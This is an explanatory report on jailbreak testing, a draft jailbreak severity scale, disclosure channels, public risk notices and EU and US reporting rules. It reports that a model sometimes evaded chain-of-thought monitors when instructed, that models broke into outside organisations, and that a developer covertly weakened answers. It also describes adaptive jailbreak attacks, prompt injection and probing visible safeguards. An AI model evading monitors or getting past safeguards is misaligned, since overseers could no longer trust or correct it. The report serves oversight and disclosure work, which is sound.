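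*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the same difference between fixed and adaptive attackers across 7,826 harmful aims and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Three AI models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's responses.

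Anthropic's internal test allows for this by using another AI model as the attacker. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, learns when it has been blocked, and can then try something else. Software can check the result of each task, such as whether the attacker encrypted a victim's files. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. This test is much closer to a real attack than a fixed list of prompts, but the result depends on how good the attacking model is, and a person may think of an attack that the model misses.

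No amount of testing can show that a safeguard will stop everything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which is what developers need to know in practice. A test can support a claim about that time, such as "Experts with inside information took at least 40 hours to break this."

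### A scale for jailbreaks

After a dispute with the US government over one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Whoever rates a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers are as good as an expert's, or greatly speed up experts | Existing tools can do the same, or the user needs expertise to pick out the answers that work |
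| Breadth | The jailbreak works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on only one software flaw, which scores zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, for someone with little skill at using AI models | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person has reported it in confidence |

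The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak might be very hard to carry out and produce work that impresses a professional hacker, or it might work for anyone but produce only what a beginner would find useful.

The four scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (no real severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is easy, public and works on everything.

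The calculated level is a minimum, so raters can raise it but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has exposed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This rule stops a developer from calculating an alarming score and then finding reasons to lower it, but the developer can still keep the level down by giving low scores on the four axes.

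### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find the flaw.

In two of the examples, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found Log4Shell then. The attacker gains something nobody else has, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third, the model gives essentially the same answer today, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing. The scoring stops at the first axis, and the result is CJS-0.

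A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a jailbreak that was severe when a model launched could drop to CJS-0 within a year even if the developer never fixed it. The lower rating is sensible for deciding whether to shut down the model, but it is a poor guide to whether the safeguards work, because they still fail just as badly. If a developer ignores a jailbreak because other tools have caught up, its next model may have the same weakness and be much more capable.

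A rating can also rise without any change to the model. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score if someone posts it online the next day. A developer should work out both ratings when the report arrives and plan its response for the higher one.

### From "universal" to "critical"

The scale also changed Anthropic's claims about Fable 5. On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model, and that it considered all the reported jailbreaks minor. In September, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

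The September claim is weaker. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and universal, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took months to develop and stayed secret might not qualify. Even the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 might not, since it took experts to find and AISI reported it privately. The September statement no longer rules out a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though it doesn't show that anyone has found one. The older claim, that Anthropic knew of none, is safe to repeat only with its date, the end of June 2026.

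By September, the company that wrote the draft was therefore using it, with the same four axes. A rating from one company is of limited use for comparing models from several companies, and OpenAI's July system card used OpenAI's own criteria.

### Who decides the score?

Critics of the scale usually complain that companies rate themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome a shared scale but point out that developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade low because they like to boast about surviving outside tests. One company may put a flaw in its top category that another considers minor.

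The Trajectory Labs test shows how much a result depends on who grades it. The testers reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted defensive work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows. Anthropic may well be right, but it also wrote the policy, made the safeguards and published the results, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it. Even if every request is within the policy, the answers together could help an attacker. In that case the policy has failed, even though the classifier applied it correctly.

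Capability gain is the easiest axis to dispute, because someone has to choose what to compare a jailbreak with. When Amazon researchers reported their jailbreak in June, Anthropic tested other models and found that they could do the same things. On Anthropic's own scale, that would mean little or no capability gain. A critic could reply that a model counts as an alternative only if criminals can get the same answer from it with its safeguards on. Another might compare the jailbreak with the tools ordinary criminals use, rather than with the best ones available. Each choice could give the same jailbreak a different score, and the scale has no arbiter.

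Resilient Cyber raises a different objection, that the scale rates the technique regardless of where the model is running. The same technique could make a customer service chatbot say something harmful or make an agent that controls a company's servers take a harmful action. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, had a similar problem. Many organisations used its basic score to decide what to repair first, although the score didn't reflect whether attackers were using a flaw or whether the affected computer mattered. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines with a method that takes more of the context into account.

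Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Moving the scale there would therefore reduce the companies' influence but not remove it. A neutral panel for disputed ratings would probably help more than moving the scale.

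Even without an arbiter, the scale makes disagreements easier to understand. A government and a developer that argue about whether a jailbreak is "serious" may mean different things by the word. By comparing four separate scores, they can see that they agree about how widely the jailbreak works but disagree about what other models can do.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Outsiders often find jailbreaks that the official testers missed, but they may have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the main routes in August 2026:

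| Developer | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cybersecurity | A public programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws | Open to anyone but unpaid; researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Bug bounties | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and can't publish without permission |
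| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No promise of action, and no suitable place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak there in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply |
| Meta | Jailbreaks are outside the scope of its programme for security flaws | – |

Surprisingly, Anthropic has an open programme for cybersecurity and a secretive one for weapons that could kill far more people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the heavy government pressure the company had just been under over cybersecurity. There is also a safety reason, since a leaked answer about a biological weapon can't be patched. That is a reason to keep the dangerous answers secret, but not to hide that the safeguards failed.

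Researchers who test safeguards have little clear legal protection. Testing a safeguard usually breaks the company's usage policy, so the company could close their accounts or take legal action. Companies often offer a safe harbour to people who report ordinary security flaws, promising not to pursue them if they act in good faith. Many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes this promise applies to, so it may not protect researchers who report one, and their report could give the company evidence that they breached their contract.

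The non-disclosure agreements sensibly prevent researchers from publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can fix it. But Anthropic's weapons programme also forbids them from discussing jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. Some researchers refuse to sign, and many post their findings on social media instead, where attackers can read them too.

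Companies may prefer not to hear about a jailbreak, because a record of an unanswered warning could help prove negligence if someone later sues over harm that a model caused. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible reason for companies' silence, though a small, overworked safety team would explain it equally well.

They propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- Limit secrecy to the harmful answers and exact prompts, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
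- Publish the rules for grading jailbreaks, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year and for every serious kind of harm.
- Share jailbreaks and fixes with other developers as a matter of routine.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once, and publish figures on how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, passing reports to the companies concerned and arranging when the details become public. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process but can't make a developer respond.

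Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in these proposals, since both would benefit from a system that credits and pays people who find jailbreaks. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. The proposals are still reasonable, and most have long precedents in software security. One drawback, which they don't discuss at length, is that the clearinghouse would hold a large collection of unfixed jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would very much like to steal. It would need much better security than an ordinary reporting website.

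A developer can protect the people who report problems to it without waiting for a clearinghouse. It can promise in writing not to ban or sue anyone who tests its safeguards in good faith, stops once they have shown the problem, and reports it privately. It should also say how quickly it will reply and when the researcher may publish, because someone who has heard nothing for three months may reasonably conclude that posting the jailbreak online is the only way to get it fixed.

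## Explaining the limits to the public

Developers write system cards and severity ratings mainly for specialists. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework or to run a small business needs much less information, but needs it in familiar words. A public explanation should answer six questions:

1. What is restricted? "Help with breaking into computers" is clearer than "cyber misuse".
2. Who does the restriction apply to? Customers should know whether vetted people can get more, and how to apply.
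3. What can still go wrong? Some people will get past the block, and it will stop some harmless requests.
4. How likely is that? The developer should give a number if it has one, and admit it if nobody knows.
5. What does a block look like? It could be an error message, a pause or an answer from a weaker model.
6. Where can people complain, and when will they get a reply?

Likelihood is the hardest of these to explain because developers know it only roughly and may fear that admitting this will make people trust them less.

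### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group instead read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report:

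| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number, while the effect of the range was too small to distinguish from chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range did reduce trust, but only about a quarter as much as the vague sentence did. In the fifth experiment, which used a live article on the BBC News website, adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate made readers see the figure as less certain but had no detectable effect on their trust in it.

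Just adding the word "estimated" didn't work either. It didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make the number seem any less certain to readers.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another saw a vague sentence saying the figure was uncertain. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague sentence reduced trust in the people who produced the number. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no detectable effect on trust, even when the figure was a forecast.

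Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in either of these studies, so a developer shouldn't expect an immediate benefit, but it may help later if something goes wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a randomised trial in which people read either a confident or an uncertain announcement about COVID-19 vaccines, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than the announcement had suggested. According to the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had read the uncertain version. A developer that announces a strong safeguard is in a similar position, because somebody may soon break it.

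*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and increased it among those who didn't. A developer's critics may therefore respond better than its supporters to a frank notice about the limits of its restrictions.

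### Why "rare" needs a number

Medicine leaflets have to explain unlikely harms to ordinary people, so researchers have studied them for decades. European leaflets have traditionally described side effects with words such as "common" and "rare", each with an official numerical meaning. Most readers don't know these meanings and guess far too high. *Words or numbers?*, which pooled ten studies, found that people's estimates were about 35 percentage points higher when they read "common" instead of a number, and about 10 points higher when they read "rare".

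People also disagree about what the words mean. In the 33 studies covered by *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, the average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 groups that researchers asked, most participants preferred numbers, with or without words.

The size of the effect depends on the subject. In *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, 939 American adults read about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. Those who read a verbal description estimated the risk of fever at 41% on average, compared with 15% for those who saw a number. For headache, the averages were 45% and 41%.

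Numbers don't fully solve the problem. In the studies behind *Words or numbers?*, at most half of the people who had read a number gave the right probability afterwards. Using both a word and a number isn't a safe compromise either. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 339 people in which the combination raised estimates for every side effect tested.

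The evidence is more mixed on whether to write "10 in 100" or "10%". Yang and colleagues report that counts helped some readers, but that no format was best for every task. It matters more to say what the number is a share of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* accepts both "10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes" and "10% of those with pre-diabetes", but warns against "the chance is 10%", because readers can't tell whom it refers to. An AI developer that announces a "2% block rate" creates the same confusion, because the figure could mean 2% of requests, conversations or customers. These could be very different numbers of people.

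Comparisons are easier if both numbers are out of the same total. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* also recommends round numbers and totals such as 10, 100 or 1,000. "9 in 100, down from 41 in 100" is therefore better than "1 in 11, down from 41%".

AI developers often use vague words for risk. In late June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Fable 5 because the summary called the risk of the model itself acting harmfully "low", while the main text called it "very low". The correction made the document consistent, but the public still couldn't tell how much safer "very low" is than "low". Nobody can honestly put a precise number on that risk, so developers should describe what they have seen, what they haven't tested, and what would change their assessment.

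### Where the medical evidence may not apply

A notice that tells the public how often jailbreaks succeed against an AI model needs a date and a warning that the rate can change suddenly. A developer could report that between 7 and 11 attempts in 100 succeed, and that range might correctly describe its test but be badly wrong a week later if somebody publishes a new jailbreak. By contrast, if a drug trial counts headaches among thousands of patients, next year's patients will probably get headaches about as often.

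The source of the information also differs. In several of these experiments, the unemployment figures came from civil servants, who don't profit if people believe them. An AI company does profit if people believe its model is safe, so readers might interpret its admissions more cynically, or be more impressed by them. Patients also read leaflets about risks to themselves, whereas a jailbreak mostly endangers other people.

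Most of the studies measured trust or understanding, which are only steps towards safer behaviour. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of medicine information and found that none directly showed fewer medication errors, hospital admissions or deaths.

### Warnings on AI products

Experiments with chatbots are more directly relevant, and the results are less encouraging. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic, which means agreeing with people even when they are wrong. One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

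- The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong.
- The third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two longer ones made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but left them about as sure that they had been right in the conflict and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment rules out a large benefit but might have missed a small one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the banners didn't change.

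*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) had more success with a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a conversation in which a model tried to change their views. Researchers measured participants' opinions before and after the conversation and found that the warning offered some protection. It came before the conversation and concerned persuasion, while the banners stayed on the screen and mostly concerned flattery, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

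A warning can also backfire. In an exploratory survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some readers took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest.

All these warnings were meant to protect people from the model's influence. A notice about restrictions is meant to tell people what they can't do and why, which is easier. But telling customers that a model gives dangerous answers doesn't make those answers less dangerous, and the banner experiment is a good reason not to count a notice as a safeguard.

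### OpenAI's overview of Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is a useful example of a developer trying to explain a restricted model briefly. It came out on launch day, September 3, and makes seven numbered points that also open the full system card. The public most needs to know the first point, which is about Astra's hacking ability.

OpenAI also deserves credit for including its fifth point, which it could easily have left to the full card, where fewer people would have seen it. OpenAI begins it by admitting that Astra's "monitorability has decreased". Developers look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appeared there, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI adds that these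 results come largely from tests in which it gave such instructions, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unfortunately, many people would have trouble reading the overview. It uses "Pareto improvement", "regression testing" and "checkpoint encryption" without explaining them. The admission about monitoring could have read:

> We check Astra's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something harmful. This works less well than it did on our last model. When we told Astra to hide what it was doing, it sometimes succeeded.

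The overview also uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times, but gives figures for only one comparison. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, so readers can't tell whether it fell from four to two or from 4,000 to 2,000.

Customers also have practical questions that the overview doesn't answer. OpenAI mentions that Astra refuses more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, but not how those users would find out or object. The overview also leaves out OpenAI's explanation, published two days earlier, of what a block might look like. OpenAI's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If the system that monitors the model for misbehaviour pauses a task, people using ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex may have to review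 the action before it continues, while in the API the task stops.

A short summary at the top isn't enough to make a document useful. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison in which 80 people used medicine leaflets with and without a section of headlines. People liked the headlines, but didn't find or understand information any better with them. In a later test of 20 people, 90% used the headlines when they began a search. A summary is therefore a good place to tell people where to find the complaints form, but the form still has to be easy to find without the summary.

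### "Significantly more robust" in plain words

OpenAI's second point is that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors", meaning that it is harder to jailbreak. OpenAI had already published numbers that would have made this claim much clearer. In its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Most people will find the failures easier to understand:

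- Astra: 100 − 91.5 = 8.5, or about 9 requests in 100 got through
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 100 − 59 = 41 requests in 100 got through

The share of attempts that got through fell by about four-fifths, which is a large improvement. But the figures don't measure what real attackers can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product. Fewer attempts should succeed with those safeguards on.

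The comparison probably also overstates Astra's advantage over OpenAI's earlier models. The card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from AI attackers that OpenAI had instructed to beat those earlier models, so a new model should do better on them even if it is no harder to jailbreak in general. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to train Astra. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

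Repeated attempts matter here too. If someone made ten independent attempts and nothing else stopped them, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 59% with Astra and over 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The public might take "9 in 100" to mean that 91 out of 100 criminals go away with nothing, so the notice has to make clear that it counts attempts. A better version would be:

> We tried to trick Astra into helping with hacking that we forbid. About 9 in 100 attempts worked, compared with 41 in 100 on our last model, GPT-5.6 Sol. We ran these tests ourselves, without the extra filters we use in our products. We designed the attempts to beat our older models, which makes Astra look better by comparison. We don't know how often real attackers will succeed, and they can try many times.

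This is longer than "significantly more robust", but a reader can use it to judge how much to rely on the safeguard.

Counting failures matters even more when both percentages are high. The system card reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures therefore fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, a drop that is easy to miss in the percentages.

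### The hidden limits on Fable 5

An explanation is of little use if customers never see it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it openly sent flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. But the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), said that the safeguards for requests about developing leading AI models "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the request before it reached the model.

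Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first figure sounds negligible, but the second shows that a few customers might have noticed a great deal. Imagine 10,000 organisations that each send 100 requests:

- Requests affected: 0.03% of 1,000,000 = 300
- Organisations affected: 0.1% of 10,000 = 10, which send 1,000 requests between them
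- Share of those organisations' requests affected: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%

The real share would be lower if the affected organisations were unusually heavy users, as AI researchers may well be, but for them it would still have been much higher than 0.03%.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the disclosure as a paragraph buried in a 319-page document. The passage is near the start of the revised system card, on pages 13 and 14, but most customers never open a system card. Those who did were furious. Open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for research that it would sabotage for others. Some critics were AI safety experts who usually agree with the company.

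Anthropic apologised the next day for making "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced the hidden limits with the visible fallback it used for the other subjects. It also rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change at the front, so later readers can see that the policy changed.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended it partly on national security grounds, because foreign adversaries could use Claude to optimise their own chips. He also writes that the original system switched researchers to a less capable model, although the card had ruled this out. If a reporter covering the story could misunderstand the restriction, ordinary customers were likely to misunderstand it too.

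### The case for hiding a restriction

Anthropic's reason for secrecy, given in a statement that Willison reproduces, was that people can probe a visible safeguard. If a notice appears whenever a request triggers the safeguard, they can change the request until the notices stop. A visible safeguard therefore has to be strong, and building one takes time. Anthropic said that it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. It warned that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

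The argument about probing is sound, but it justifies hiding only how the safeguard works. Anthropic could keep the classifier's rules secret and still tell customers each time it had restricted an answer. Without such a notice, a researcher who gets bad code from Fable 5 can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer. She might spend a week looking for a fault in her own work, or publish a false result. Customers outside AI research would have reason to worry too, because a company that secretly weakens answers on one subject could do it on others.

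*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, says it is legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from using its model to build leading AI models, even if the motive is partly commercial, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. A developer that believes a subject is too dangerous for a full answer can refuse openly. If it thinks that even a detailed refusal would help an attacker, it can give only a general reason.

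### "Safe", "open" and "too dangerous to release"

Some words mislead people even when the developer means them honestly.

| Word or phrase | What people may think | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | It can't cause serious harm | What the developer tested, what failed and how often |
| Safer | Using it involves less risk overall | Which harm became less likely, and compared with which model |
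| Open | Anyone can inspect it and do anything with it | Whether people can download the weights, see the training data and use the model commercially |
| Too dangerous to release | Nobody outside the company can use it | Which ability is dangerous, who has access already and what would change the decision |

The word "safer" is especially tricky. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" because it responded better than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests. But Astra is also much better at hacking, so it could do more damage when its safeguards fail. Anthropic handled a similar problem well in June by describing the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". "Low" is vague, but the description would not lead readers to think the new model was safer than earlier ones.

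The phrase "too dangerous to release" usually leaves out a condition. Goldman reports that Anthropic first judged models of the Mythos class too dangerous for the public, then released Fable 5 about two months later because it now trusted its safeguards. These decisions are consistent if the first meant "too dangerous to release without better safeguards". But to people who had heard only the short version, the company seemed to have changed its mind just after filing to go public.

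That timing encourages suspicion that such warnings are marketing, because a product supposedly too powerful for ordinary people sounds very desirable. After the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raised the concern that the restriction was, in effect, "great marketing". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that Fable 5's hidden limits strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

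A warning can be good publicity and still be true. Companies do benefit from looking powerful, and OpenAI was also accused of seeking publicity with its warnings about GPT-2 in 2019, when it had little evidence of danger. The evidence in 2026 was much better, and included tests of Mythos 5's hacking ability by AISI, which doesn't sell models. For GPT-5.6, the government asked for the limited release.

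A developer that restricts a model gives critics something to check if it names the dangerous ability, lets outsiders test it and states what would end the restriction. People are right to be suspicious if the developer says only that the model is too powerful for the public.

### A one-page notice

Before publishing a notice, a developer should watch people use it. In one study that Yang and colleagues describe, readers of three medicine leaflets located only 75% of the topics they were looking for, and understood about 90% of what they found. Together, these figures mean that readers both found and understood roughly two-thirds of the topics:

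- 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68, or 68%

A good average score can also hide a failure on the most important point. American researchers tested a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, on 710 people. About 98% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. A developer could ask test readers a similar question, such as "The model refused your request and you think this is a mistake. What would you do next?" If several of 20 people can't find the complaints form, the developer should move it, even if the group did well on the other questions.

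The hosted model and the figures in the notice below are invented. A developer could show the notice when a customer opens an account, and link to it from every block message.

> **What Example 4 won't do, and what can go wrong** (last updated December 1, 2026, with earlier versions and changes listed at the bottom of our safety page). We block help with breaking into computers, writing harmful software, and making biological or chemical weapons. We also block some advanced biology and computer security work, because we can't tell from a request who is asking. These blocks apply to all ordinary accounts, free or paid. Scientists and security workers can apply for wider access, and we decide most applications within 10 working days. Someone may still get past our blocks and use the model to hurt people. In November, our staff made 1,000 attempts to get forbidden hacking help, and 12 worked.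 We have fixed the problems we found, but we expect that there are others. We don't know how often real attackers succeed, and that could change in a day if someone publishes a new method. We also wrongly block about 4 in every 1,000 harmless requests, and about 60 in every 1,000 for biology questions. When we block a request, we'll show you a message with the blocked subject and the name of any weaker model that answers instead. We never weaken an answer without telling you. One block doesn't mean that you have done anything wrong, and we won't close your account because of it. If you think we made a mistake, you can press "Report a mistake" under the message, and a person will reply within five working days. If you disagree with the reply, you can ask someone who wasn't involved in the first decision to look again. If you find a way past our blocks, please tell us privately through the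 "Report a safety problem" link, and don't post it online. We won't ban you for reporting a problem in good faith.

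## Explaining the limits to regulators

Customers read a notice to decide whether and how to use a model. A regulator may have to decide whether anyone can use it at all. For that it needs evidence that would confuse most customers, and some that would help criminals:

- Test evidence: how many attempts testers made, what access they had, when they stopped, and what the model actually wrote.
- A comparison with other models: whether someone who gets past the safeguards gains anything that a rival model or a search engine wouldn't provide.
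- Confidential detail: for example, how an unfixed jailbreak works.
- A named contact: someone who answers the phone on a Friday evening and has the authority to change the safeguards.
- A promise to report changes: a new jailbreak or a rewritten classifier can make last month's results worthless.

Sharing confidential details with a regulator is risky, because an agency that collects working jailbreaks becomes a target for spies. A developer can reduce the risk by describing the weakness in writing and demonstrating it on the company's own computers, without giving the agency the prompt.

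### The rules in December 2026

How much of this a developer must provide depends on where it does business. The table lists the main rules for the most advanced models in Europe and the United States.

| Rules | What the developer reports about safeguards | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (in force) | Every safeguard and its limitations, test results, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | The EU's AI Office | By the day of release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
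| California's SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026) | General restrictions on use, results of catastrophic-risk assessments, and the role of outside testers | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | At release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents | At release; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
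| US executive order of June 2, 2026 (voluntary) | No set report; the developer lets the government use the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |

### What the EU asks for

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The others have to show that they comply by some other means.

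The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on safeguards. A developer that signs the code promises to give the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The developer describes each safeguard and its limitations, and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can read the model's answers as well as the scores. The AI Office gets all this without redactions, unless a national security law requires them.

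The most useful requirement is probably that the developer justify accepting the remaining risk and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. Even if none occurs, it normally has to send a new version every six months for its most capable models.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. After learning of its model's involvement, the developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to someone's health or property. Under the code, reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less inclined to delay while they consult lawyers.

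Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require changes to it, and ask its developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, but it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

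Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned the two companies about models that had broken into outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged these insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safeguards in response. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December. A developer can easily predict such questions, so it should answer them in its first report.

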